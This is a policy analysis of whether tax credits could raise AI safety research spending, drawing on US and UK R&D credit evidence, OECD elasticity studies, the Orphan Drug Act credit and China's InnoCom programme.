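If a developer divided a $100 million research budget as Anthropic divided its compute in July 2026, it would spend $6 million on safety and $94 million on everything else. At 8.2 percent, the American credit would cover about $490,000 of the safety spending and $7.7 million of the rest. Each dollar of research would cost the developer 91.8 cents, whether or not it went to safety. Because safety would be no cheaper relative to capability, a research director deciding where to assign engineers would face the same trade-off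 as before the credit.

If the lower cost led the developer to do 10 percent more of both, it would add $600,000 of safety work and $9.4 million of other work. The danger could increase despite the added safety work if safety gets harder quickly enough as models improve, as in the race model by Jensen and colleagues.

The usual argument for a general research credit is that other people benefit from a company's discoveries. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that research returns two to four times as much to society as to the firm that pays for it, and calculates from them that the credit's effective rate should rise from 8.2 percent to 14 or 21 percent. It also notes that companies racing to be first can spend too much on research, though studies find that the benefits outweigh this problem on average. Frontier AI may well differ from the average, since both its benefits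 and its harms to others could be unusually large. Estimates based on ordinary firms' sales also can't include the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

If Congress added a 25 percent credit for safety research alone to the existing credit, a dollar of safety research would cost 66.8 cents, while a dollar of other research would still cost 91.8 cents. The director would then have a reason to move the next team to safety. Congress could get part of the same effect, and save money, by withdrawing the general credit from capability research, which would make safety research 8.2 percent cheaper by comparison.

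Withdrawing the credit would be politically difficult in Washington. The Joint Economic Committee's *Putting Innovation at the Center of Pro-Growth Tax Policy* (2026), which presents the views of the committee's Republican chairman, argues that American support for research is already low. By its figures, now that research costs are immediately deductible again, a large, profitable American firm can lose about 7 cents before tax on each dollar of research and still break even after tax, compared with 32 cents in China. Some companies might move their research and safety teams abroad if the credit disappeared.

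One advantage of equal credit rates is that a developer gains nothing by reporting capability research as safety research. With a 25 percent supplement for safety research, it would gain 25 cents for each dollar it relabelled. Companies would also start with no official record of their past safety spending, because they have never had to report it separately.

In South Korea, a large company can earn a credit of up to 40 percent on research in a strategic technology but no more than 2 percent under the ordinary volume credit, so it has a strong incentive to classify its projects as strategic. This could help safety research, since a company may successfully describe adversarial testing as part of developing generative AI.

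If safety testing doesn't qualify for the Korean list that covers generative AI research, the credit works against safety. A company would pay as little as 60 cents for a dollar of generative AI research but 98 cents for a dollar of testing outside the list, which is up to 63 percent more. Korean and American law both exclude routine quality tests from research, so the safety work that looks least like invention gets the least help. The American credit favors research by a much smaller margin, with a company paying 91.8 cents for a dollar of qualifying research and a full dollar for testing that doesn't qualify.

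South Korea could correct this fairly easily by adding robustness, evaluation and security to its list, perhaps at a higher rate. It already varies the credit by technology and firm size, and its August 2026 tax plan would add better terms for firms in the regions, according to Samil PwC's *2026년 세제개편안* (2026). But it is much easier to check whether a company is in the regions than whether its research makes AI safer.

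### Whether developers owe enough tax to use a credit

In the United States, the research credit and other general business credits can offset only about three quarters of a large company's income tax. To use the $210 million credit from the earlier example in one year, the developer would need to owe about $280 million in income tax before credits. At a 21 percent tax rate, that requires $1.33 billion of taxable income after deducting the $2 billion it spent on research.

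Google, Microsoft and Meta earn large profits from other businesses, so they are more likely to have tax to offset. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI itself and are less certain to have any. Anthropic's $131 billion of cash doesn't show whether it will owe tax, because money raised from investors isn't taxable income. Its research and development cost $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, and it can immediately deduct whatever part of that was for domestic research. It would owe income tax only if its revenue exceeded all its deductible costs.

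Even a profitable developer may have to wait to use all its research credits. American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of their taxable income. A developer with $5 billion of profit and at least $4 billion of past losses would pay tax on $1 billion, or $210 million. Under the three-quarters limit, it could use at most about $157 million of research credits.

A company can apply unused credits to the previous year's tax or carry them forward for up to 20 years. But at a 10 percent discount rate, a credit used five years late is worth 62 cents on the dollar. That delay would reduce the 8.2 percent incentive to about 5 percent, and for a start-up that may never make a profit, the incentive could be close to nothing.

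A small company can also use up to $500,000 of research credit a year against its payroll taxes if its gross receipts are under $5 million and it had none before the last five years. This could help a new company that tests AI models for others, but not the many AI safety groups that are nonprofits, because tax-exempt organisations aren't eligible.

Making the credit refundable would solve the timing problem. Immediate payment is worth an extra 38 cents per dollar of credit to a developer that would otherwise wait five years. If the government borrows at 4 percent, paying early costs it about 18 cents. Refundability is therefore a fairly cheap way to strengthen the incentive for companies that will eventually owe tax. For companies that never owe tax, the government bears the full cost of a credit that would otherwise have expired.

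The Joint Economic Committee opposes refundable credits. It argues that a credit against future tax screens applicants, because only companies that expect to make taxable profits in the United States will value it. Its main example is the refundable credit for semiconductor factories. The official projection was $24.25 billion over five years, but researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics estimated in March 2025 that the cost could pass $73 billion. Much of that increase came from companies building more than expected, which was the purpose of the credit, so it is weak evidence against refunds. It does show that an uncapped credit can cost far more than projected when an industry is growing quickly.

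The screening argument also applies better to industrial policy than to safety. A government that wants successful chip factories has good reason to favour firms that expect to be profitable. The public benefits from safeguards on a dangerous model whether or not its developer makes money, and a company short of cash may be the most tempted to cut testing.

The global minimum tax once provided a further argument for refunds. Its original rules counted a refundable credit as income and a nonrefundable one as a reduction in tax. In the committee's example, a company with $1 billion of profit, $200 million of tax and a $100 million research credit would have an effective rate of 18.2 percent if the credit was refundable but only 10 percent if it wasn't. In the nonrefundable case, foreign governments could have taxed the company up to the 15 percent minimum, cancelling out half the credit. An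 international agreement has since removed most of this disadvantage for American companies.

Refunding the whole research credit would be an expensive way to support safety. If Anthropic kept spending at its rate in the first half of 2026 and all of its research qualified, its simplified credit would be between $1.4 billion and $2.7 billion a year, depending on what it spent in the previous three years. About 6 percent of that would go towards safety if Anthropic divided its spending in the same way as its compute. A separate refundable credit for 25 percent of its safety spending would cost roughly $300 million a year, based on the rough estimate that it spends a little over $1 billion a year on safety.

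Even the cheaper version would send public money to a company with plenty of cash. Congress could limit refunds to smaller firms, such as independent testers, and let large developers carry their credits forward. To reach the nonprofits, Congress would need a grant or other payment, because they owe no income tax and so have little use for an ordinary credit.

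## The UK's research tax relief and whether such relief raises spending

Firms that claim a research credit often report more research over time, but they might have done more research anyway. To measure a credit's effect, economists need to see what similar firms did without it. This became possible in the UK in 2008, when the government doubled the size limits for its more generous research relief. Firms just under the new limits then got a much larger tax break than firms just over them.

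### Comparing firms on either side of a limit

The UK introduced its relief for small and medium-sized firms in 2000 and extended it to large firms in 2002. It let firms deduct more than they had spent on research. From 2008, a smaller firm could deduct an extra 75 percent of its research costs and a large firm an extra 30 percent. At the 28 percent corporate tax rate of the time, the extra deductions were worth 21 pence and 8.4 pence per pound of research. A smaller firm without profits could take cash instead. Unlike the American credit, the relief covered all qualifying research.

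The new limits were €86 million of assets, €100 million of sales and 499 employees. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, concentrated on assets, because many British firms don't report their sales or staff numbers. A firm with €85 million of assets should be much like one with €87 million, apart from its tax relief. If research jumps at the limit, the relief is the likeliest cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, the equation for patents was

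patents after 2008 = a + b × (1 if below the limit, 0 if above) + trend in assets + c × patents before 2008

The trend allows for the fact that bigger firms tend to do more research, and b is the jump at the limit.

The comparison would fail if firms had kept their assets down to qualify. The team therefore sorted firms by their assets in 2007, before the new limits applied, and found no unusual cluster just below €86 million. No other government programme used the same limits, so another subsidy is unlikely to explain a jump at that limit.

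The sample contained almost 5,900 firms with assets between €61 million and €111 million. Only 329 of them claimed for any research in the three years after the change. The averages per firm are therefore small, and the estimates are imprecise.

| Yearly average per firm | Before the change | Jump at the limit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | £74,000 | £63,400 | £500 to £126,300 |
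| Patent applications | 0.066 | 0.052 | 0.015 to 0.089 |
| Patent applications by each closely related firm, in small fields | 0.286 | 0.085 | 0.020 to 0.150 |

These jumps understate what the relief did for a firm that received it. Sales and staff also affected eligibility, so having assets below the limit raised a firm's chance of getting the better terms by only about 35 percentage points. Dividing £63,400 by 0.353 gives roughly £180,000 of extra research for a firm that moved to the better terms. Its spending would have risen from £74,000 to £254,000, with a midpoint of £164,000. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that the better terms cut the after-tax cost of research by 27 percent, also measured from the midpoint. The price elasticity is then

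(180 ÷ 164) ÷ 0.27 = 4.1

This is a very strong response, since most earlier studies found elasticities between one and two. It is also uncertain, because the data rule out an elasticity below 1.4 at the usual 5 percent level but leave a wide range above that. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2016) put the elasticity at about 2.6 in an early version of the paper.

### Was the new research real?

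The patent data make this study more convincing than one based only on spending. A firm that relabels its ordinary engineering as research will report higher spending, but it won't have more inventions to patent. Patenting also rose, and the effect lasted until at least 2015. The increase included heavily cited patents and patents filed in the United States, Europe or Japan, where filing costs more. Each additional patent cost around $3 million in extra research, within the normal range of $1 million to $5 million. Some relabelling could still have occurred, and the UK relief later had serious problems with fraud and error.

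A safety credit would have to be evaluated by something other than patents, since AI developers publish much of their safety work without patenting it. Evaluators could count published methods that other labs have tested and adopted, but they would have to start counting before the credit took effect.

In fields with no more than 200 firms, one firm's relief also clearly raised patenting at other firms working on similar technologies. Across all technologies, it had no measurable effect on other firms' patenting. By one estimate, an extra pound of research raised patenting at each closely related firm by about 40 percent as much as at the firm that did the research. A more cautious calculation gives 22 percent. AI safety is also a small field where one lab's discovery can change what the others do, so a credit could have similar benefits if labs share their findings.

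The relief mostly led firms that were already doing research to do more of it, with little effect on whether a firm did any. The response came almost entirely from industries where firms hold little cash relative to their capital. These firms probably had worthwhile projects they could not finance, particularly during the financial crisis that coincided with the change. In another version of the paper, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020) estimated an elasticity of only 1.3 for firms that were not short of finance.

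### Do very large firms respond?

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying their result to firms of every size. The British firms near the limit spent an average of £74,000 a year on research and development, while Anthropic spent $9.74 billion in half a year.

This matters for their estimate of the whole British scheme, which is that £962 million of relief a year led to £2.25 billion of extra research. (Their text gives a ratio of about 1.3, but these figures imply 2.3.) More than half of the estimated increase came from large companies, for which they assumed an elasticity of 1.4, the lowest value their data on smaller firms allowed.

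The best recent evidence on firm size comes from *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025), which uses records from 19 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The records are confidential and could not leave each country, so national experts ran the same code on their own data. The team then combined the results for groups of firms in the same country, industry and size class. When a government changed its tax terms, they measured how research in each group changed relative to firms of the same size and industry in other countries.

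They also checked which firms had claimed the relief, and found that fewer than half of eligible firms in a typical group had. Earlier cross-country studies had assumed that every eligible firm claimed, which made the relief look about 40 percent less effective than it was for firms that used it.

The elasticity was 1.3 for firms with 10 to 49 employees, 1.0 for firms with 50 to 249, and 0.3 for larger firms. The last figure was not statistically different from zero, though by a rough calculation it could be as high as 0.7. For research-intensive large firms, the elasticity was essentially zero. Large firms adjusted more slowly than small ones, but allowing for the delay did not change the result.

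These large firms received about half of all the relief. So although small firms responded well, a dollar of relief produced on average only about 60 cents of new research spending.

Large firms did respond in some ways. Appelt and colleagues found that relief raised spending on research machinery and buildings by similar proportions in firms of all sizes. An earlier article about the OECD work, published on the economics site VoxEU, reported that large firms also outsourced more research. A credit might therefore persuade a large AI developer to hire outside testers or buy chips for safety work, even if it didn't hire more safety staff. The existing American credit is badly designed for this because of how it treats contractors and purchased chips.

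The OECD sample included no American firms. Nirupama Rao's 2016 study of US tax returns from the first decade of the American credit found an elasticity of 2, according to Appelt and colleagues. But Rao's method gave every firm equal weight, and most firms in such samples are small. *Impacts of R&D Tax Incentives*, a 2017 set of OECD slides, lists Rao's work among the studies that found stronger effects in small firms. An elasticity of 2 is therefore probably too high for the largest American companies.

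Official British evaluations found the opposite pattern. *Evaluation of the Research and Development Expenditure Credit (RDEC)* (Scott and Glinert, 2020), written for the UK tax authority, HMRC, estimated that each pound of relief under the credit used by large companies produced £2.40 to £2.70 of extra research. The earlier scheme for large companies produced about £2.35, according to HMRC's *Evaluation of the research and development expenditure credit* (2020). A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the scheme for smaller firms produced only 60 pence to £1.28. If the large-company credit covered about a tenth of the cost of research, Scott and Glinert's figures imply an elasticity of around 3, or ten times the OECD estimate for large firms.

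These results are hard to reconcile. The threshold study and the official evaluation reach different conclusions even about the British scheme for smaller firms, perhaps because most claimants were much smaller than the firms near the €86 million limit. The OECD estimates are probably the better guide for a frontier AI developer. They distinguish firm size from research intensity, and they use statistical surveys, in which a firm gains no tax advantage by exaggerating its research. But the OECD category of large firms starts at 250 employees, and nobody has published an elasticity for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI.

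The UK has since merged its main schemes and kept extra support for research-intensive firms, according to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026). Future evaluations may therefore be more informative about companies that resemble AI developers.

### What a 25% credit would buy

Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on safety and Congress introduces a 25 percent volume credit. Each dollar of safety work now costs the developer 75 cents. The rough rule used earlier, which multiplies the elasticity by 25 percent, works best for small changes in price. For a cut this large, economists usually hold the elasticity constant over the whole change:

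new spending level = $40 million × (1 ÷ 0.75)^elasticity

With an elasticity of 1, spending rises to $53.3 million. The developer does $13.3 million of new work, and the credit, at a quarter of total spending, costs the government the same amount. With an elasticity of 0.3, spending rises to only $43.6 million, and the government pays $10.9 million for $3.6 million of new work.

| Elasticity | Evidence for it | New safety spending | Cost of the credit | New spending per $1 of credit |
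|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Large, research-intensive firms (Appelt and colleagues) | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| 0.3 | All large firms (Appelt and colleagues) | $3.6 million | $10.9 million | $0.33 |
| 1 | Medium-sized firms (Appelt and colleagues) | $13.3 million | $13.3 million | $1.00 |
| 1.3 | Small firms (Appelt and colleagues) | $18.1 million | $14.5 million | $1.25 |
| 2 | American tax returns (Rao) | $31.1 million | $17.8 million | $1.75 |
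| 4.1 | British firms near the limit (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues) | $90.1 million | $32.5 million | $2.77 |

In the last row, the developer more than triples its safety budget for a quarter off the price, which is hard to believe of a company with plenty of cash. A small firm that tests other companies' models might respond more like the firms in the lower half of the table. Congress could get more for its money by capping how much spending each company can claim for. Appelt and colleagues estimate that relief produced the most research per dollar in countries that cap it, such as Norway, or favour smaller firms, such as Australia.

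A credit that produces 33 cents of new work per dollar can still be worthwhile. Most of the $10.9 million moves from taxpayers to the developer, but raising it also costs the economy something because taxes discourage useful activity. The 2020 version by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cites an estimate of 40 cents per dollar, which would make that loss about $4.4 million. The developer values the new work at 75 cents or more per dollar spent, so the gap between its cost and its value to the developer adds at most $0.9 million. To be worthwhile, the extra $3.6 million of safety work would therefore have to save outsiders roughly $5 million, or about $1.40 per dollar spent. In the testing example at the start, outsiders saved $3 per dollar. Taxpayers might still object to giving $10.9 million to a rich company for so little new work.

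### Why safety spending may respond differently

These elasticities describe research in general. A company can't do much more research in total without finding more money, but it can expand safety research by moving resources from other projects. If safety is 6 percent of a developer's research budget, a developer that spends $40 million on safety spends about $627 million on other research. Moving 2 percent of that other spending to safety would provide almost all of the $13.3 million increase. The elasticity of safety spending could then be close to 1 even if total research didn't grow.

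Relabelling exploits the same opening. A developer could move the $13.3 million on paper only, and its tax return would show the same elasticity.

Other features of safety work could weaken the response. The formula assumes that more projects steadily become worthwhile as the price falls, but a flat credit does little for work that mostly protects outsiders. A developer may also set its safety budget to satisfy a regulator, a large customer or its own published framework, in which case cost would have little influence on how much safety work it does.

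Even after passing a credit, Congress would struggle to learn how strongly spending responds to it. Even with 329 firms that had research claims near the limit, the British study's estimate for spending was barely distinguishable from zero. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and each would watch how the others responded.

### When the money goes into pay

A subsidy can also raise spending without buying much more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries. Training a scientist takes years, so when the government spends more on research, employers compete for the same people and wages rise. He compared American scientists' wages with federal research spending over several decades and found that wages rose significantly with spending, especially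 in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that standard estimates of research policy's effects might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Firms without subsidised projects also had to pay the higher wages, which could reduce their own research.

Goolsbee studied mainly direct government spending, but a tax credit could also raise researchers' pay. In 2013, Lokshin and Mohnen examined a Dutch tax incentive for research wages and found that it raised pay only modestly. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think higher pay is unlikely to be a major problem in Britain, because inventors move easily between countries. They add that patents would not have risen so much if the relief had only made researchers more expensive.

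The patents show that firms receiving the relief did more research, but they are weaker evidence about the country as a whole. If the relief raised researchers' pay throughout Britain, firms on both sides of the limit paid more, and comparing them could not reveal the increase. A firm below the limit might also have hired researchers away from a firm above it, which would widen the gap without adding any research. The gains at related firms suggest that such hiring was not the main effect, at least in small fields.

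Even a modest rise in researchers' pay could offset much of a tax credit's effect on safety research. Suppose the developer spends its $40 million entirely on salaries, and an elasticity of 1 raises that to $53.3 million. If pay rises by 10 percent, the larger budget buys only as much work as $48.5 million did before. The real increase is then $8.5 million instead of $13.3 million, and the public pays $1.57 for each extra dollar's worth of research. With an elasticity of 0.3, a 9 percent pay rise would use up the whole increase.

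Safety researchers are scarce, as the 2025 forum post suggested, but many people who now work on capability have similar skills. A credit that draws them into safety work would achieve its purpose, even if developers had to pay them more. It would do harm if it drew staff from nonprofit testing groups, which can't use an ordinary tax credit and may not be able to match the higher salaries. Developers would then report more safety research while independent scrutiny of their models declined.

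AI may ease the shortage of research talent. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development work. A developer that can assign more AI agents to a safety problem needs computing power as well as people. A safety credit is too small to affect the world price of chips, so more of the subsidy could buy extra work. But people still have to choose the problems and judge whether the results can be trusted. If there are too few of those people, the credit may raise their pay while the agents produce more findings than anyone can check.

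## The US tax credit for rare-disease drugs

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Testing a drug is expensive even when few people will need it, so companies had neglected treatments for many rare diseases. Congress offered them a tax credit for part of the cost. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* calls the act a blueprint for AI safety and points to the hundreds of orphan drugs that have won approval since.

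### From designation to approval

A company first asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to designate its drug as an orphan. The disease must affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or the company must have no reasonable hope of recovering its costs from American sales. The original act had only the cost test, and few companies responded because unprofitability was hard to prove. Congress added the patient limit in 1984. The company also needs a "medically plausible basis" for believing the drug will work (Orr, 2023, *Congress Must Fix the Inflation Reduction Act Before Millions Lose Treatment*), but it can apply before it has much data.

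After designation, the company can claim a credit for human trials until the FDA approves the drug. Laboratory and animal research doesn't count, and neither do trials that someone else paid for. Foreign trials count only in special cases, such as when there are too few American patients.

The credit was originally 50 percent of eligible costs. Companies' inflation-adjusted claims rose from about $280 million in 2005 to $1.5 billion in 2014, according to Brennan (2017) in *Updated: House and Senate Pass Tax Overhaul*. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the credit and the Senate proposed cutting it to 27.5 percent. They settled on 25 percent from 2018, which they expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

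A company can also deduct the trial costs that the credit doesn't cover. On $100 million of trials, a company used to get a $50 million credit and save another $17.5 million by deducting the remaining $50 million at the 35 percent tax rate of the time. It now gets a $25 million credit and saves $15.75 million by deducting the remaining $75 million at 21 percent. The credit is still generous, because it has no baseline and so pays the full 25 percent on every extra dollar, compared with about 8 percent typically for the general research credit.

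Approval brings seven years of market exclusivity, during which competitors can't sell the same drug for the same disease. People disagree about how much this matters. Crowley, of the rare-disease company Amicus, told BioCentury (2024) that exclusivity was the most powerful incentive in the act. Rogoyski, in *The Orphan Drug Act and the Myth of the Exclusivity Incentive*, argues that ordinary patents provide most of the protection from competitors. The act also provides research grants and advice on designing trials.

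### Why approvals are a poor measure of the credit

Supporters of the act often compare the number of orphan drugs before and after 1983. A congressional survey found that companies had brought only 10 drugs for rare diseases to market in the previous decade, but the count depends on how an orphan drug is defined. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* estimates that 58 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 could have qualified as orphans, or three to four a year.

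Other things changed after 1983. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* points out that companies can probably charge more for a new orphan drug than they could then, and that drug-development technology has improved. *Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity as a conditional public-law entitlement* credits the act's incentives with a rise in orphan designations from about 800 in 1993–2002 to 3,600 in 2013–2022. But the credit's rate never rose in those years, and Congress halved it partway through the second period, so something else must explain much of the increase.

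Even a perfect estimate of the act's effect would not show how much of it came from the credit, because the same designation makes a drug eligible for both the credit and exclusivity.

### Yin's comparison with more common diseases

To account for broader trends, the economist Wesley Yin compared rare diseases with diseases just too common to qualify. In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006), Yin counted new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 rare diseases and 148 more common ones. All of them came from a list of long-recognised diseases, so companies could not affect the result by inventing new categories. Yin treated 1984, when the patient limit was introduced, as the start of the policy.

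| New trials per year | 1981–83 | 1984–94 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 11.3 | 72.3 | 6.4 times |
| More common diseases | 19.3 | 70.1 | 3.6 times |

Trials for rare diseases increased 6.4-fold, while trials for diseases not covered by the act increased 3.6-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves an increase of about 78 percent that the general trend does not explain. Yin's estimate of this increase, from a statistical model, is 68 percent.

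If the act raised trials by 68 percent, about 40 of every 100 subsidised trials were new, and companies would have run the other 60 anyway. At a 50 percent credit, the public paid about $1.25 for each new dollar of trials. The implied price elasticity is about 0.75, assuming the credit caused the whole increase and the average trial cost the same as before. At that elasticity, a 25 percent credit would add $9.6 million to a $40 million AI safety budget and cost the government $12.4 million. This return is better than the OECD estimates imply for large companies, but it is probably too optimistic because the drug companies also gained exclusivity.

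The 68 percent estimate has other weaknesses. Yin had only three years of data from before the policy, and trials for rare diseases were already growing faster than the others, from 7 in 1981 to 16 in 1983. The estimate is too high if that difference would have continued without the act, or if companies moved money to rare diseases from the slightly more common ones in the comparison group. However, companies could not carry unused credits to other years until a 1996 law allowed it, according to the FDA's *Tax Credit for Testing Expenses for Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*. The credit was therefore worth little to a loss-making start-up in the years Yin studied, and may have had more effect on such firms since.

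The increase faded, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the act. New trials rose by 182 percent in the first three years, but the effect was less than half as large after that. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, most of the response was a short burst. Yin thinks companies were finishing drugs they had shelved as unprofitable. The increase lasted longer for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, but only nine diseases were in this group, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

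Yin (2008) explains the pattern in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, the published version of the study, by noting that a tax credit lowers costs but doesn't raise revenue. If hardly anyone will buy the drug, even half-price trials may not be worth running. An AI safety credit could produce a similar burst as developers finish safety tools they have already half built. An evaluation after two or three years might then make the credit look much better than it would prove to be.

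### What happened when the credit was halved

The 2018 cut offered a second test of the credit's effect on trials, but the only study of that effect appears to be a master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022). Yang compared trials for rare and common cancers from 2010 to 2019. After the cut, the estimated number of trials in each group of similar studies fell by 2.45 for rare cancers relative to common ones. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 7.61 to a rise of 2.72, so the data are consistent with no effect. In the simple averages, trials grew slightly more for rare cancers (22 percent) than for common ones (20 percent).

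This is weak evidence that the credit doesn't matter. Yang had only two years of data after the cut, and companies plan trials well in advance. About 41 percent of the trials had no industry funding and so were not eligible for the credit. Cancer drugs can also sell for high prices, which may make companies respond less to a tax break than they would for other rare diseases. And the same law cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. The Tax Foundation notes that some of the law's changes strengthened research incentives and others weakened them.

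Still, if halving the credit had caused a collapse, it should have shown up in trials funded only by industry, where companies had the most to lose. The estimated fall there was 1.2, smaller than for trials with other funders, and again not distinguishable from zero.

### Dividing common diseases into rare ones

A company with a drug for a disease that affects 300,000 people can get the credit by testing the drug on only the 150,000 with the most severe form. Once the drug is on the market, doctors can prescribe it to everyone else with the disease. Yin calls this practice "balkanization" and estimates that it accounts for 25 percent of the trials the act generated. At least 10 percent were relabelled trials that companies would have run anyway for the whole disease. The remaining 15 percent were new research, but for markets larger than Congress had meant to subsidise.

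Several findings support this interpretation. After the act, trials for rare subtypes grew far more for diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than for more common diseases. The resulting drugs sold well beyond their official markets, with more than three times as many prescriptions as other orphan drugs approved for equally small groups. Yin also followed six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and AIDS, whose patient numbers grew past the 200,000 limit. New trials for the diseases themselves fell by 30 percent while trials for qualifying subtypes almost quadrupled, so some of the lost research had evidently just been relabeled as research on subtypes.

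Defenders of the act can reply that many subtypes are medically real. Patients with different genetic forms of a disease may need different drugs. Companies also increasingly subdivided diseases that were already rare in the 1990s, even though they had nothing to gain by it. By Yin's rough count, 60 of the 240 orphan drugs approved by then came from artificial divisions and another 60 from genuine ones. A strict rule against subtypes would have put both groups at risk. In 2017, the Senate considered a narrower fix that would have limited the credit for drugs already approved for a common disease, according to Brennan's *Senate Tax Plan Seeks to Reform, Rather Than Repeal, Orphan Drug Tax Credit* (2017). A company could have avoided that limit by seeking approval for the rare subtype first.

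### Paying for drugs that companies would have developed anyway

Yin's results imply that most subsidised trials would have happened without the act, and an industry-backed estimate by Ernst & Young supports this. The estimate, which RAPS reported during the 2017 debate, was that a third of orphan drugs, or 67, would not have been developed without the credit. Companies used it to argue for keeping the credit, but it also means that they would have developed the other two thirds without it.

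Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. The evidence is thin. Yang cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that the credit amounted to only 0.3 percent of research spending in the early 1990s, with small firms probably getting a disproportionate share. Yang also cites a 2018 government report in which some companies said they chose which diseases to work on for other reasons. If small, cash-poor firms accounted for much of the response, the credit is a poor precedent for companies like Anthropic and Google.

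The credit can be worth its cost even if most of the drugs it subsidizes would have been developed anyway. The economist Frank Lichtenberg, quoted by the Pacific Research Institute (2017), estimated that each additional orphan drug approval eventually prevents 499 deaths. If that is roughly right, the public could subsidize two drugs it would have had anyway for each additional one and still get good value, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI safety project.

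### Subsidised drugs that earn a fortune

About 9 percent of approved orphan drugs have reached blockbuster sales, according to *Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity*. The researcher Tu told Medical Xpress (2023) that companies make as much from orphan drugs as from their other products, since they can charge one patient a million dollars instead of a million patients one dollar each. Tu questioned why companies should also get special advantages for these drugs.

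Nobody knows in advance which drugs will succeed, and the profits on a few have to cover the failures, but a government can wait to see how much a drug earns. One Percent Steps' *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) proposes keeping the credit, dropping exclusivity and taking the credit back from drugs that earn enough to show they never needed it. Japan similarly taxes an orphan drug that earns more than 100 million yen a year until the company has repaid its subsidies, according to RAPS. Eyal-Cohen and Tu are working on a paper called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall" (listed in the CV, Eyal 2026).

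This kind of recapture avoids the main problems with the AI plan's version. A tax authority can look up a drug's sales, and a company has no reason to regret high sales or hide them from the public.

### What an AI safety credit could copy

Designation is the easiest part of the credit to copy. A body such as NIST could publish a list of safety problems, and a developer would have to register a project under one of them before its costs counted. Developers could then no longer relabel the previous year's engineering work as safety work. But there is no equivalent of a patient count to show whether a project is about safety. The FDA can check patient counts against medical studies, and companies still found ways around the patient limit.

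A drug company that chooses an artificially narrow label also can't advertise the drug for other uses. According to Yin, companies rarely split up the most common diseases because they would lose too many sales. But an AI developer that registers a commercial project as alignment research gives up nothing, because it can still use the results in every product it sells. Congress could make developers more reluctant to register their most valuable capability work by requiring them to publish subsidised methods or license them cheaply to competitors.

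Clinical trials are harder to copy. Some AI safety work resembles a trial. For example, a planned set of tests on one model before its release has a beginning and an end, and the developer could define failure in advance. Research into how models form goals has no such endpoint, so a credit limited to trial-like work would exclude it.

The FDA also examines the trial results to decide whether to approve the drug, so the IRS never has to judge whether the science was any good. A company that ran a sloppy trial to collect the credit would waste the part of the cost that the credit doesn't cover. In the United States, a developer can release an AI model without anyone's approval, so an auditor would have to assess the safety work solely for the credit.

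One of the bills now before Congress could change that by giving a regulator the power to block dangerous models. Even then, an AI safety credit might add little. The law also requires trials for orphan drugs, but a company can avoid the expense by not developing the drug, and the orphan drug credit makes that less likely. The leading AI companies will build their next models regardless, so most would run any required tests without a subsidy.

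The largest difference from AI safety work is that a successful drug trial gives the company something to sell. Safety work that mostly protects outsiders is more like drugs for the rarest diseases, for which Yin found that the credit had only a brief effect. Exclusivity would not help, because a seven-year monopoly on a good way to detect deception in AI models would leave every other company's models less safe.

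A government could instead supply the missing revenue by offering a prize for solving a particular safety problem. The prize would pay the developer for a result that protects the public, even if no customer wanted to buy it. But the judges would need a reliable way to tell whether the problem had been solved. Clinical trials provide this for drugs, but most AI safety research still has no equivalent.

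## Misreported claims in China's high-tech tax cut and the US carbon capture credit

The FDA reviews the results of a drug trial whether or not the company claims a tax credit. Most research subsidies have no such check. Firms report their own spending, and the tax authority rarely looks at the research itself. A firm that carefully relabels other spending as research leaves little evidence in its tax return, but economists can sometimes detect relabeling by comparing thousands of returns.

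### A tax cut for reaching a threshold

China's InnoCom programme cut the profit tax rate for approved high-tech firms to 15 percent, while most firms paid 25 percent. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. From 2008 the minimum was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. The firm also had to employ enough graduates and research staff, earn 60 percent of its sales from high-tech products and pass a special audit.

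Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and a research budget of 28 million, or 2.8 percent of sales. Spending another 2 million on research would raise that share to 3 percent and save the firm about 10 million in tax, a jump that economists call a notch.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms bunched only at the threshold for their size, which was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large firms, so the tax cut is by far the most likely explanation. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, showed no bunching before that year and a lot afterwards.

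The team then estimated how much reported research had risen. They fitted a smooth curve to the firms too far from a threshold to have reacted to it, and used it to estimate how many firms would have reported each level of research without the programme. They took the difference between the curve and the actual returns as the increase.

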